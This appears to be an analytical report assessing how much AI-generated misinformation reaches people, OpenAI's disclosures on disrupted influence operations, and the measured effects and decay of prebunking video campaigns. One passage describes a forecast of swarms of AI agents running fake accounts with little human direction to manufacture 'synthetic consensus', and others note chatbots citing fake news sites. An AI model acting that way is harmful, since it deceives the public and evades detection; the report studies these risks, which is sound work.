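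Data on accounts suggest that false content reaches more than a fringe audience. Science Feedback listed the 50 most-viewed accounts on these topics for each platform and language. About 34 percent of them on TikTok had repeatedly posted false or misleading content, compared with 26 percent on X and about 23 percent on Facebook and YouTube. Such accounts have fewer followers than credible ones, but on most platforms they get far more interactions per follower. On YouTube they average 440,000 followers, compared with about 1.5 million for credible channels, but get 11 times as many likes, comments and shares per post for each follower. Multiplying the averages gives them roughly three times as many interactions per post as credible channels. On TikTok, the same calculation gives credible accounts three to four times as many. Fake accounts can also add likes and comments, so these ratios may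 overstate how many real people were interested.

Advertising income also gives people a reason to make videos that get watched, since they are paid only when people watch. Propagandists, by contrast, can consider a website useful even if nobody reads its articles, as DC Weekly's operators apparently did. Science Feedback found signs that 81 percent of eligible YouTube channels that repeatedly posted falsehoods shared in advertising revenue, compared with 90 percent of credible ones. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) reported AI-made stories that play on compassion to make money, and fake footage of events such as the theft at the Louvre. The claim that extra content goes unseen therefore probably holds better for state-run filler than for commercial video.

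People who see a false story don't necessarily believe it. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* combined survey answers with Twitter data on 139 viral news articles to estimate how many users both saw a story and were likely to believe it. False stories reached people of varied politics, but the likely believers held more extreme views and tended to see the stories earlier than sceptics did. In simulations, the usual platform remedies did little for these users unless applied soon after a story began to spread. This favours prebunking, which can be done before a story appears, provided the videos reach these users.

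### What happened to operations that OpenAI exposed

OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence campaigns and reports on what the campaigns achieved. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on a single platform, to 6. Many achieved little. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) covers a Russian-run network whose main X account had 172 followers and never got more than four retweets on a post. Its YouTube channel, which featured an AI-generated newsreader, had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, or about 5,100 each, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone shared the videos further. OpenAI had earlier rated the operation 3 because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites, but lowered the rating to 2 after other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

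Other cases look similar. OpenAI gave the lowest rating to a set of likely fake accounts that spread false claims about a ChatGPT data leak, because most of the posts got little or no response. It found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts in a related Chinese operation that tried to stir up anger over American data centres. OpenAI put another campaign at the low end of category 2. Only one of that campaign's accounts had a sizeable following, 17,000, and the operators had probably taken it over from someone else.

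In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the International Burke Institute, a fake research institute promoted from Russia. Its website listed real experts who had never heard of it, and its posts appeared on at least five platforms. Brandt notes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that most of the posts drew few views and that OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of category 3. Brandt worries more about how much the operators had built than about how many people they reached.

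The operations that did break out got their material into real news outlets. One Chinese-origin campaign had very few followers on social media but placed long articles criticising the United States in Latin American media, possibly by paying for them, and OpenAI rated it 4. The Iranian campaign in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, also did better with articles than on social media. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that its operators published nearly 100 articles under seven fake journalists' names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

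The October report also covers a Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI rated 5, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted. Its operators produced fake leaked documents, and some of the claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators said they had emailed schools in Lima in the name of the regional education authority, telling them to hold events that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. The operators also took credit for events they'd had nothing to do with, so OpenAI doesn't trust their account of their success.

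AI did not do most of the work in that campaign. OpenAI's staff mostly saw the operators using ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and local employees who didn't know whom they worked for produced much of the published research. OpenAI has exposed 30 such operations in two and a half years, and it says those that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

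This evidence covers only operations that somebody caught. OpenAI can see people who use its own models, but not a careful operator running an open-weight model on a private computer. The company also has some interest in concluding that its tools made little difference. But view counts and follower numbers are public, and the pattern holds across operators from three countries.

### Elections, fake accounts and chatbots

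Evidence on elections consists mostly of counts of accounts and sites, which don't show what share of the election content voters saw was AI-made. Before Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026, for example, NewsGuard identified 34 TikTok accounts posting AI content that attacked Péter Magyar, the challenger to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. The closest figures to a share come from October 2025 and cover four European countries. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that health made up 57 percent of the AI-made false posts on TikTok and 61 percent on YouTube. Politics, migration, climate and the war in Ukraine together therefore made up less than half of the AI-made false posts on each platform, and about 2.6 percent of all the TikTok posts in the sample.

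Groups of accounts that use AI and act together already exist, as the Hungarian videos and the Iranian comments show. In the cases OpenAI exposed, people directed the campaign and used the model to write for them. Specialists forecast a different kind of campaign, in which large numbers of AI agents run their own accounts, reply to each other and adapt to what works, with hardly any human direction. *Industrialized Deception* describes this prospect and the "synthetic consensus" it might produce. None of these operations worked that way, but that is weak reassurance, because a network of agents that behaved like ordinary users would be the hardest kind to find. Fake accounts have so far struggled to get an audience, and agents would face the same problem.

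Chatbots offer a way around this problem. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR, the US public radio network, that ChatGPT was drawing on a set of fake local news sites before the November midterms, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 responses to NPR's questions about close House races, about half the total. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate.

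NPR could not find out who runs the sites, and it isn't known whether AI wrote them. They were deceptive because they claimed to be local newspapers, so this is more a case of disguised campaigning than of false stories. It is still relevant to exposure, because a site with only 16 articles appeared in the answer to a direct question, and a voter who asked the same thing could have been sent there too. In a separate test, NewsGuard found that Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, repeated state-sponsored falsehoods about the Iran war half the time when prompted about them. Nobody has measured how many people get such answers in everyday use.

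### How far exposure may have grown

Volume has at least doubled by most measures, and some counts suggest much more. Exposure has grown less, and the European survey allows a rough estimate of the upper limit. On TikTok, AI-made posts were 24 percent of the false total. If people would not have watched other falsehoods in their place, AI added 24 false posts for every 76 they would have seen anyway, raising exposure by about 32 percent. The same calculation gives 23 percent for YouTube, 8 percent for Facebook, 5 percent for X and 3 percent for Instagram.

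The lower bound is zero, because a person who watches an AI-generated doctor recommend lemon juice might otherwise have watched a human one do so, in which case AI did not increase the amount of false content they saw. The true figure for any platform probably lies between the two bounds, but there is no good evidence on where.

Both figures describe October 2025 and leave out machine-written text and chatbot answers. AI video has had another year to spread since then. Under the pessimistic assumption that its share of TikTok's false content had doubled to 48 percent by the end of 2026, AI would have raised exposure to false content there by at most about 92 percent compared with no AI. A reasonable range for late 2026 is therefore an increase of zero to a third on video platforms, with a doubling as the worst case, and zero to a tenth on other platforms, where the upper figure is less certain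 because AI text is not counted.

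## What the field campaigns measured

Between 2022 and 2025, Google's Jigsaw unit took part in seven prebunking campaigns that ended with a survey of the public. All seven surveys measured whether people who had recently seen a video could spot a manipulation technique. The gains that the teams published range from 1.5 to 21 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from differences in who answered and how the question was designed, so a larger gain does not necessarily mean a better video.

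### Two videos on American YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of their five animations on YouTube in 2022, one on emotional language and one on false dichotomies, which present two options as if they were the only ones. Viewers identified the technique in a test headline about five percentage points more often than the control group. The effect size was h = 0.09, just below the team's threshold of 0.10, but a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance in 22,632 answers.

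The false-dichotomy video worked better than the emotional-language video, with an h of 0.13 against 0.05. An h of 0.05 is about two and a half points if half the control group answers correctly. The team wrote three test headlines for each video, and the results varied even more between headlines. Viewers of the false-dichotomy video beat the control group by about ten points (h = 0.21) on a headline that presented better schools and less crime as a choice. Viewers of the emotional-language video did no better than the control group (h = 0.01) on a headline about an airline's kindness to its passengers that "will make you tear up". The video had warned them about outrage and fear, so they may reasonably not have thought of a heartwarming story as manipulation.

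The team chose these two videos because both had done well in the laboratory. Their scapegoating video had a much smaller laboratory effect (d = 0.28, compared with 0.68 for the false dichotomies video). It was not part of the campaign, so the campaign gives no evidence that it would have worked on YouTube.

About 4 percent of the viewers who got the question answered it. All of them had watched for at least 30 seconds. Only 967,347 of the 5.4 million people reached (18 percent) watched that long. If those who skipped the video learned nothing, the average lift across everyone reached was about 0.9 points. Van der Linden and colleagues later described the campaign's average boost as 5 to 10 percent, more than the original paper reports.

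### From Central Europe to Ukraine

Jigsaw's 2022 campaign about Ukrainian refugees was much larger than the American one, but much less is publicly known about its results. Jigsaw said that in two weeks its videos reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks, roughly 14 million people. It also said that viewers had become better at discerning disinformation tactics, but gave no figure. Klepper (2023), in *This is a good news story*, reported for the Associated Press that the videos had 38 million views, equal to most of the three countries' combined population, but a person who watched all six would count six times. Klepper also reported that the effect was strongest in Poland, while in Slovakia the researchers found "little to no discernible effect", possibly because the videos were dubbed rather than made for a Slovak audience.

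In 2023 Jigsaw worked with Moonshot, a company that works to reduce online harms, on campaigns that taught people to recognise manipulation techniques. The German videos, for people aged 18 to 55, covered fearmongering, whataboutism (answering a criticism by pointing to somebody else's faults) and decontextualisation (taking real material out of its original setting to mislead, such as passing off an old explosion as a new one). Their makers avoided the war in Ukraine, energy and COVID-19. The Indonesian campaign was for people aged 18 to 34 on Java. Local influencers presented its lessons as a game show before the presidential election. The average lift was 5.4 points in Germany and 1.8 points in Indonesia.

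The largest campaign ran from 15 May to 19 June 2024, around the European Parliament elections. According to Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*, it reached over 120 million people on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland. Moonshot aimed it at people aged 45 and over, who vote more than younger people and tend to have weaker digital skills. In three 50-second animations, a cartoon detective explained scapegoating, decontextualisation and discrediting (using false or misleading claims to damage someone's reputation). Germany, France and Italy also got unskippable 20-second versions.

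YouTube asked a random sample of viewers one question within 48 hours of showing them a video. The survey covered 304,565 people in Germany, France, Italy and Poland. On average, viewers recognised the technique 1.53 points more often than the control groups did. Three of the twelve combinations of video and country showed no effect: discrediting in Germany, and both discrediting and scapegoating in Poland.

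The survey covered about 25,000 people for each video in each country. If half of them were controls, chance alone could move a single lift by about 1.2 points either way at the 95 percent level, so a measured lift of one point for one video in one country could easily reflect no real effect. The average across all twelve results is more precise, with a margin of roughly 0.35 points. The campaign very probably had a small but real effect on recognition.

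A campaign in Ukraine a few weeks later produced a much larger lift. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* gives an average of 8.7 points for three videos, in which local influencers explained techniques through jokes and family conversations in the kitchen. Most of that average comes from the video on astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement), which had a lift of 17.8 points. If the average weights the videos equally, the other two had lifts of about 4 points each, a little less than the German campaign. Moonshot suggests that the astroturfing video did so well because it gave Ukrainians a name for something they already saw often. That is plausible, but part of the lift may then come from learning the word, since someone who has often seen fake grassroots campaigns can still fail the question if they don't know the term.

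### Twenty-one points on Instagram

The British Instagram campaign of February 2025 had the highest lift and the smallest survey. Of the 403 viewers who answered the poll, 59.6 percent gave the right answer, compared with 38.2 percent of the 403 people in the control group. The lift was 21.4 percentage points (95 percent interval 14.6 to 28.0, Cohen's h = 0.43). A second poll five months later found a similar gap.

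The poll showed a made-up headline and offered two answers, fearmongering and false dilemma. People who guessed would be right half the time, and the control group did clearly worse than that. *Campaign data appendix for “Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds”* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) gives the full answer counts. They show the same pattern in a pilot poll, where 38 percent of 69 control users were right, so the result was not a fluke of one sample. Viewers beat the control group by 21 points, but they beat guessing by about ten.

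The layout of the poll may explain the control group's score. The team always put the correct answer on the left so that choosing it would take a deliberate action. But Instagram users tap the right side of the screen to move to the next story, so someone trying to skip the poll could have chosen "false dilemma" by accident. If a quarter of the control group's answers were such accidents and the rest were guesses, the group would score about 38 percent. Viewers who had watched half of the lesson on manipulation would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the lift would partly measure how carefully people tapped.

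Viewers also responded to 0.85 percent of the polls they saw, compared with 0.34 percent for the control group. The team argue that the bias from people choosing to answer is the same in both groups, but that is hard to accept when one group responded two and a half times as often. Dividing people by birth month is a smaller problem, because there is little reason to expect people born in April to be better at spotting fearmongering than people born in June. A larger problem is that every viewer in the poll had chosen to watch half the video. Meta, which owns Instagram, also selects who sees an advertisement based on how likely they are to respond.

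The viewing figures are also odd. Of 472,612 plays, 41,784 got three-quarters of the way through the 19 seconds and only 128 reached the end. The sudden drop probably reflects how Instagram shows or counts story advertisements, but it is unclear whether viewers saw the last few seconds of the lesson.

Only 12 percent of the people the campaign reached watched at least half the video. If the others learned nothing, the 21-point lift among the watchers averages about 2.6 points across the whole audience, which makes the campaign look less exceptional. The same adjustment gave 0.9 points for American YouTube. A separate result on clicks was positive but tiny, with 0.31 percent of the polls shown to viewers leading to a click on a link about prebunking, compared with 0.11 percent in the control group.

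### The seven campaigns compared

Moonshot says the German, Indonesian and EU campaigns together reached over 170 million people, which leaves about 50 million for the two 2023 campaigns.

| Campaign | Audience | Reach | People surveyed | Lift in points | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, 2022 | General public | 38 million views, number of people unclear | No figure | No figure; little or none in Slovakia | Hardly any results to check |
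| United States, YouTube, 2022 | Adults who had recently watched news | 5.4 million | 22,632 | About 5 | Only people who watched 30 seconds got the question |
| Germany, 2023 | Aged 18 to 55 | About 50 million together with Indonesia | No figure | 5.4 | No sample size or margin of error |
| Indonesia, 2023 | Aged 18 to 34, on Java | See Germany | No figure | 1.8 | No sample size or margin of error |
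| Five EU countries, 2024 | Aged 45 and over | "Over 120 million" | 304,565 in four countries | 1.53 | Reach may count one person up to three times |
| Ukraine, 2024 | Aged 18 to 55, later everyone | No figure | No figure | 8.7 | One video accounts for most of the average |
| United Kingdom, Instagram, 2025 | Aged 18 to 34 | 375,597 | 806 | 21.4 | Control group below chance; about 1 percent or fewer answered |

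### What "1.5 million people" means

The main claim for the EU campaign is that at least 1.5 million viewers became better at recognising manipulation. Moonshot calculated this figure by multiplying lift by reach. For example, it counts 21,000 people as improved if a video with a lift of 2.1 points reaches a million people in France. The totals were 0.43 million for scapegoating, 0.53 million for decontextualisation and 0.56 million for discrediting, or 1.52 million overall.

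That total counts a person once for each technique they learned to recognise, so the number of different people lies somewhere between 0.56 and 1.52 million. It is near the top of that range if a different set of people learned from each video, and near the bottom if the same attentive minority learned from all of them.

The campaign's claim about reach may count the same people more than once. Moonshot lists how many people each video reached in each country. In Germany, the scapegoating video reached 13.2 million, the decontextualisation video 12.9 million and the discrediting video 13.0 million. The figures for all videos and countries add up to 123.7 million, or 119.7 million without Hungary, where a smaller campaign ran. The "over 120 million people" in the headline is therefore probably the sum that includes Hungary. That headline is right if the three videos reached entirely different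 people, but if they all reached the same people, the campaign reached about 40 million.

The German figures probably count some people more than once. They add up to 39 million, and Germany has only a little over 40 million residents aged 45 or over. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because some advertisements also went to users whose age YouTube didn't know, but it is hard to believe that nearly everyone in that age group saw exactly one of the three videos. People who use both YouTube and Facebook could also be counted twice. Biddlestone and colleagues describe the 120 million as YouTube users, while Moonshot counts users across all three platforms.

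The reach figure may also include people who saw little of the video. Moonshot treats it as the number of people who watched, but an advertising platform normally counts everyone who was shown an advertisement. This matters little for the unskippable 20-second advertisements but could matter a great deal for the 50-second ones. If YouTube had surveyed only people who watched most of the video, and only 18 percent of those reached had done so, as in the American campaign, the 1.5 million would fall to about 270,000. Moonshot doesn't say how the reach divides between the two lengths, so the correct figure could be anywhere from about 270,000 to 1.5 million.

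The Ukrainian claim of 495,000 people comes from the same kind of multiplication. Dividing it by the 8.7-point average implies a reach of about 5.7 million, which may again count the same person three times.

### The EU videos in a twelve-country experiment

Three months after the elections, Biddlestone and colleagues tested the EU videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over in 12 countries. Participants watched one of the videos or, as a control, a minute of Lionel Messi's football highlights. Only about 3 percent of those who watched a prebunking video remembered seeing it before. Some of the 12 countries had no paid campaign, and people forget advertisements quickly, but most participants lived in countries where the campaign had supposedly reached every YouTube user in their age group.

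Participants then judged 16 or 18 short statements. Each statement had a manipulative and a harmless version, and participants were randomly assigned one of the two. One manipulative statement used scapegoating, blaming teenagers' online shopping addiction for the failure of local businesses. Its harmless counterpart gave the share of Americans who have a shopping addiction. The harmless statements let the team measure discernment, which the American YouTube survey could not.

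The paper reports effect sizes of d = 0.08 to 0.38, but the lowest and highest values come from different tests. Participants rated how manipulative each statement was on a seven-point scale. The 50-second videos widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and harmless statements by d = 0.08 to 0.12. Ratings of harmless statements stayed the same, so the wider gap came from higher ratings of manipulative ones. Of the 20-second videos, only the one on discrediting widened the gap.

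The higher figures come from a multiple-choice question about which technique a statement used, with "none of the above" as the right answer for harmless statements. Each of the six videos also made people more likely to see a technique in a harmless statement. The long scapegoating video led to about 14 more right answers per 100 manipulative statements and about 8 more wrong answers per 100 harmless ones, based on converting the paper's effect sizes into percentages.

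The team scored this question by subtracting the share of right answers on harmless statements from the share of right answers on manipulative ones, so mistakes on harmless statements raised the score. Under that rule, a person who calls every statement scapegoating gets 100, the highest possible score, while a person who answers everything correctly gets zero. The 8 extra mistakes therefore added to the video's score. Counting them as mistakes leaves a net gain of about 6 points, which is a d of roughly 0.1. The decontextualisation video also comes out at roughly 0.1. Both figures are close to the result from the rating scale, so d ≈ 0.1 summarises this experiment better than a range that runs up to 0.38.

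The team call the mistakes on harmless statements a "backfire" effect and offer explanations. The question included two decoy techniques that no video had explained, which may have confused people, and the harmless statements were not a very reliable test. In the earlier American laboratory studies, only the video on personal attacks had this effect, but in this experiment all six videos did. The effect matters for every YouTube lift in the table, because those surveys gave credit for naming the technique and at least the American one never used a harmless headline. If people on YouTube respond as they did in the experiment, every 14 extra right answers in the survey come with about 8 new mistakes that it didn't record. The rating-scale results support the statement in Moonshot's report that "we did not make individuals distrustful of accurate information", but the multiple-choice results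 do not.

A similar pattern appeared with techniques that people's video hadn't covered. According to the supplement by Biddlestone and colleagues, the long scapegoating video made people better at labelling manipulative examples of decontextualisation (d = 0.21) but worse at recognising harmless ones (d = −0.23), which left their overall discernment unchanged. Results were again better on the rating scale, where the long decontextualisation video improved discernment on both other techniques.

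The effect on sharing was also mixed. After every video, people said they were more willing to share harmless statements, which improved the balance between the harmless and manipulative statements they would share. But only the long decontextualisation video made them less willing to share manipulative statements, and only slightly (d = −0.04), while the long scapegoating video made them more willing (d = 0.07). On these figures, people mostly became more willing to share in general, although Moonshot writes that its call to stop the spread of misinformation had succeeded.

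### Dividing laboratory effects by six

Moonshot also used the experiment to estimate the campaign's effect in Belgium and Hungary, where it could not run a YouTube survey. It divided the laboratory effects by six because research on nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, had suggested that laboratory results are about six times as strong as real-world ones. Moonshot adds that the American inoculation videos were five or six times as strong in the laboratory as in the field. After the division, the average gain was 1.61 points, close to the 1.53 that YouTube's surveys had found.

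The averages agree much better than the individual results. Four countries had both kinds of measurement, and in four of their twelve combinations of video and country, the two methods gave different results on whether the video worked at all. Dividing the laboratory results by six implied a lift of 1.05 points for the discrediting video in Germany and 1.62 in Poland, and 2.31 points for the scapegoating video in Poland. YouTube's surveys found no effect in any of the three. In Italy, the discrediting video produced a lift on YouTube but none in the laboratory. Dividing by six may give a fair idea of the average size of a campaign's effect, but it seems of little use for choosing which video to run where.

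The American results give some reason to doubt Moonshot's claim that dividing laboratory effects by six is conservative. The false-dichotomy video had a d of 0.68 in the laboratory and an h of 0.13 on YouTube, a ratio of about five to one. The emotional-language video had a d of 0.49 and an h of 0.05, a ratio of about ten to one, and a repeat of the laboratory test gave a d of 0.67, which raises the ratio to about thirteen to one. These ratios are rough because d and h are different measures. Still, a planner who divided the emotional-language video's laboratory effect by six would have expected at least one and a half times the effect measured on YouTube.

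### Why the lifts differ

No campaign experimentally tested what makes a campaign work, and most explanations came after the results. Some evidence supports these explanations, but there is usually a counterexample.

Length is the only factor that has been tested directly. In the 12-country experiment, the 50-second videos raised recognition of manipulative statements more than the 20-second versions did for all three techniques. The effect for scapegoating was d = 0.36 with the long video and 0.21 with the short one, and for discrediting it was 0.21 and 0.10. The short decontextualisation video came close to the long one. Platforms can make a short advertisement impossible to skip, so a larger share of the people it reaches get the whole lesson. Comparing campaigns is little help in judging the effect of length, because the highest lift came from a 19-second video with a very unusual poll.

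Moonshot favours local presenters as the explanation for the result in Ukraine, and the weak result of the dubbed videos in Slovakia is consistent with this. The Indonesian campaign is evidence against it, because that campaign also used local influencers and a format designed for its audience, but its lift was only 1.8 points. Moonshot doesn't discuss the difference.

The effect of a video probably depends on how relevant the technique is, as the astroturfing video suggests, and on how many people already know it. In the 12-country experiment, the scapegoating video helped people in western and central Europe but did almost nothing for those further east, who were already better at recognising scapegoating. A campaign can therefore have a low lift because many of its viewers already knew the technique.

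The videos also worked better on people with more education. In Moonshot's breakdown, the discrediting video improved discernment by 2.8 points among more educated viewers and 0.15 among less educated ones, and the scapegoating video by 3.7 and 0.6. Biddlestone and colleagues worry that this could widen the gap between people who are hard to mislead and people who aren't. The effect of age seems less clear. Germans aged 18 to 55 had a lift of 5.4 points in 2023, compared with an average of 1.53 among older Europeans a year later. But the young Indonesians hardly did better than the older Europeans.

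The test itself may explain as much as any of these. In the American campaign, one team using one platform found lifts from almost nothing to about ten points, depending on the headline, a wider range than the gap between the German and Indonesian averages. The makers also adjust their videos before launch. *Video ad and pilot campaigns appendix* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tried three versions of the video and different versions of the poll for Instagram. In the pilots, 14 percent of plays of the original version got halfway through, against 5 and 9 percent for the alternatives. Small changes in how a video looks affect who keeps watching, and those are the people the survey questions.

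### Who ran the tests

Google has a stake in all of these results. Biddlestone and colleagues list Google and Jigsaw as the funders of the 12-country experiment, and several of them work for Jigsaw or Moonshot. Moonshot helped make the campaigns in Germany, Indonesia, the EU and Ukraine, and then reported on how well they worked. Klepper reported that by 2023 van der Linden, who worked with Google on the Central European campaign, was also advising Meta.

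The journal papers report unfavourable findings, such as the Instagram control group's poor score and the mistakes on harmless statements. The campaign reports are more one-sided. Moonshot writes that its EU videos worked "regardless of country, technique, or video length", although its own footnote lists three failures on YouTube. The journal paper found that ratings of manipulative and harmless statements moved further apart in only five of the 12 countries, but most of the national samples were too small to detect an effect as small as d = 0.1, so real effects may have gone undetected. For Germany, Indonesia and Ukraine, Moonshot's reports give lifts but not the number of people who answered, so readers cannot work out how much of each figure could be due to chance.

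## How long the effect lasts

YouTube questioned American viewers within a day of the video and European viewers within two days. A false story may arrive weeks later, so a campaign's value depends on how much of the effect remains by then. Researchers know far less about these later effects. According to the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, most studies have checked for an effect at isolated dates without tracing how it declines. Without that data, modelers have to make assumptions. The simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which applies the 2022 YouTube results to Twitter users, assumes that viewers stay inoculated for a full month.

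### A text, a game and a video

The most thorough attempt to trace how the effect declines is *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025). They ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans, using a text, a browser game and a video to inoculate people, and tested them at intervals of up to a month.

One group read a text warning them about a misleading petition, as in van der Linden's early climate experiment, while a control group sorted words. Participants then saw the petition either immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, and estimated what share of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. Among those tested immediately, the control group's average estimate fell from 84 to 80 percent after the petition, while the inoculated group's rose from 85 to 92. The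 effect was d = 0.74 in the immediate test, falling to 0.38 at 8 days and 0.28 at 29 days.

A half-life, the time an effect takes to halve, makes the pace of this decline easier to see. If an effect falls from d₁ to d₂ in t days, then

half-life = t · ln 2 / ln(d₁/d₂)

From the first day to day 8, the half-life is 8 × 0.693 / ln(0.739/0.384), or about 8 days. From day 8 to day 29, it is 21 × 0.693 / ln(0.384/0.281), or about 47 days, so no single half-life fits both periods. At the early rate, only d = 0.07 would have been left on day 29, a quarter of what the team measured. A planner who applied the later rate from the start would underestimate the loss in the first few days.

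The estimates are rough, though. The margin of error on day 29 is 0.09 to 0.47, and a constant half-life of 20 days, starting from an effect of 0.60, would fit within the margins on all three dates. The slowdown is likely, since people forget most things quickly at first and more slowly later, but this experiment can't prove it.

The three figures come from different groups of people, so the curve doesn't track individuals over time. The team tested each participant only once after the text because earlier work had shown that repeated testing prolongs the effect. The curve also reflects people who were willing to come back, since 24 percent of participants dropped out before the 8-day test and 48 percent before the 29-day one. The test was fairly easy too, because it asked about the scientific consensus, which the text had covered. People had to remember a fact rather than spot a technique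 in unfamiliar material.

Roozenbeek and van der Linden introduced the game Bad News in 2019. Players rated manipulative posts as less reliable immediately after playing (d = 0.78), but nine days later the effect was 0.24 and no longer statistically significant. Heavy dropout had left about 135 people per group instead of the 220 the team had wanted, and the confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.50, so the experiment could not determine whether about a third of the original effect remained or none.

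Maertens and colleagues found that the effect of a short video on emotional language lasted a month only in people who rated posts immediately after watching it. In the first of their video experiments, separate groups rated posts either immediately or two weeks later. In the last, everyone rated posts immediately and again about 29 days later. The team count the early test as a kind of booster, which is why they write in their abstract that video inoculation can last a month, and in their discussion that its effect lost significance within two weeks without a booster.

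| Lesson | Effect at once (d) | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days with a booster | Dropout by the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 48% |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant | 47% |
| Video on emotional language, everyone tested at once | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster | 60% |

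The video's effect after a month was 0.23, or 78 percent of the original 0.30, but the 0.23 covers only the 2,220 people who completed every session, while the 0.30 covers all 5,703 who rated posts on the first day. Those who finished had an average age of 53, compared with 46 in the two earlier video experiments, so younger people probably dropped out in larger numbers. If the people who dropped out had also learned less, the effect on those who finished started above 0.30 and shrank more than the percentage suggests.

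In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected to calling an effect "long-term" when it had lasted 30 days, and wanted the team to drop the comparison with vaccines, which can protect people for decades. The team replied that memory researchers call anything beyond a few seconds long-term. They kept the title but added a passage acknowledging that psychological inoculation protects less well than a vaccine and wears off sooner. The reviewer's objection is fair for anyone planning a campaign, since an election season lasts well over 30 days.

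The effects of other interventions can fade too. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks about COVID-19 whose effects disappeared within weeks. It also cites an hour-long media literacy class in India that produced no measurable improvement.

### Why reminders of the lesson helped more than warnings

If McGuire was right that a sense of threat motivates people to build a defence, the effect should fade as that sense fades, and a fresh warning should restore it. A simpler rival explanation is that people forget what they learned. Maertens and colleagues combine the two in a model where motivation helps people take in the lesson and memory then determines how long it lasts.

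Researchers showed people a second video nine days after the first. Some saw the original again. Others saw a threat booster, which used emotional music and warnings about manipulation but explained nothing, or a memory booster, which explained the technique again without the music or the warnings. A fourth group saw an unrelated video. At 29 days, the team measured discernment on a seven-point scale and compared the results with those of a control group that had seen no inoculation video. The original video had improved discernment by 0.44 points on the first day.

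After a month the advantage was 0.34 points without a booster, 0.36 with the repeated video, 0.38 with the threat booster and 0.64 with the memory booster. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.10, so only the memory booster was clearly better than no booster. Maertens and colleagues stress that the effect remained significant in all the boosted groups, but it was also significant in the unboosted group. Campaigns usually reinforce a message by showing the same advertisement again, which in this experiment made almost no difference to how well people judged posts.

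None of the boosters raised motivation. The memory booster and the repeated video both improved scores on a quiz about the original video, while the threat booster did not. This fits the memory account, except that the repeated video did little to improve discernment, even though it raised quiz scores slightly more than the memory booster (d = 0.33 versus 0.27). Perhaps people stopped paying attention to a video they recognised. The quiz may also have measured the wrong kind of memory. One question asked which example the video had given, such as changing "serious accident" to "horrific accident", and a viewer could remember that detail without noticing similar language in a new headline.

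Similarly, in the text experiment, reading the message a second time greatly improved recall, but people who did so were not significantly more resistant than those who had read it once (0.48 against 0.28). The game's five-minute booster also improved recall but had no detectable effect on how people rated posts.

The rest of the evidence for the memory account is correlational. Across all five experiments, people who remembered more of the lesson resisted misinformation better. But the team didn't control how much anyone remembered, and attentive participants would probably do well on both the quiz and the posts. One reviewer, the communication researcher John Banas, doubted that the threat booster could have worked, because it gave people nothing to think about. The team agreed and added this point to their discussion. The experiment shows that a bare warning is a poor booster, but a warning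 attached to new content might still be useful.

Maertens and colleagues suggest that the text's effect lasted longest because it dealt with one story, which is easier to remember and recognise than a general technique. If so, prebunks that teach a technique cover more stories but fade sooner. The comparison is loose because the text, game and video also differed in topic and in what the test asked. Still, it is evidence against the hope that people will retain a technique once they have learned it.

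### Practice on the first day

In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect of an inoculation video lasts longer when people rate social media posts immediately after watching it. After 48 hours, participants who had done so were still better than a control group that never saw the video at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42). Participants who had watched the video but rated no posts until then were no better than the control group (d = 0.01). A second experiment found much the same with a game, and evidence that the early test worked by strengthening memory of the lesson.

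The experiments were fairly small, with 503 and 673 people. The reported significance of the 0.42 effect implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, and if the other comparison was equally imprecise, it could have missed a remaining effect of 0.1 or 0.2. Saying the effect was gone in two days is therefore too strong, but a large drop is hard to dispute. Several of the paper's authors helped develop the videos, so the result didn't come from critics of the approach.

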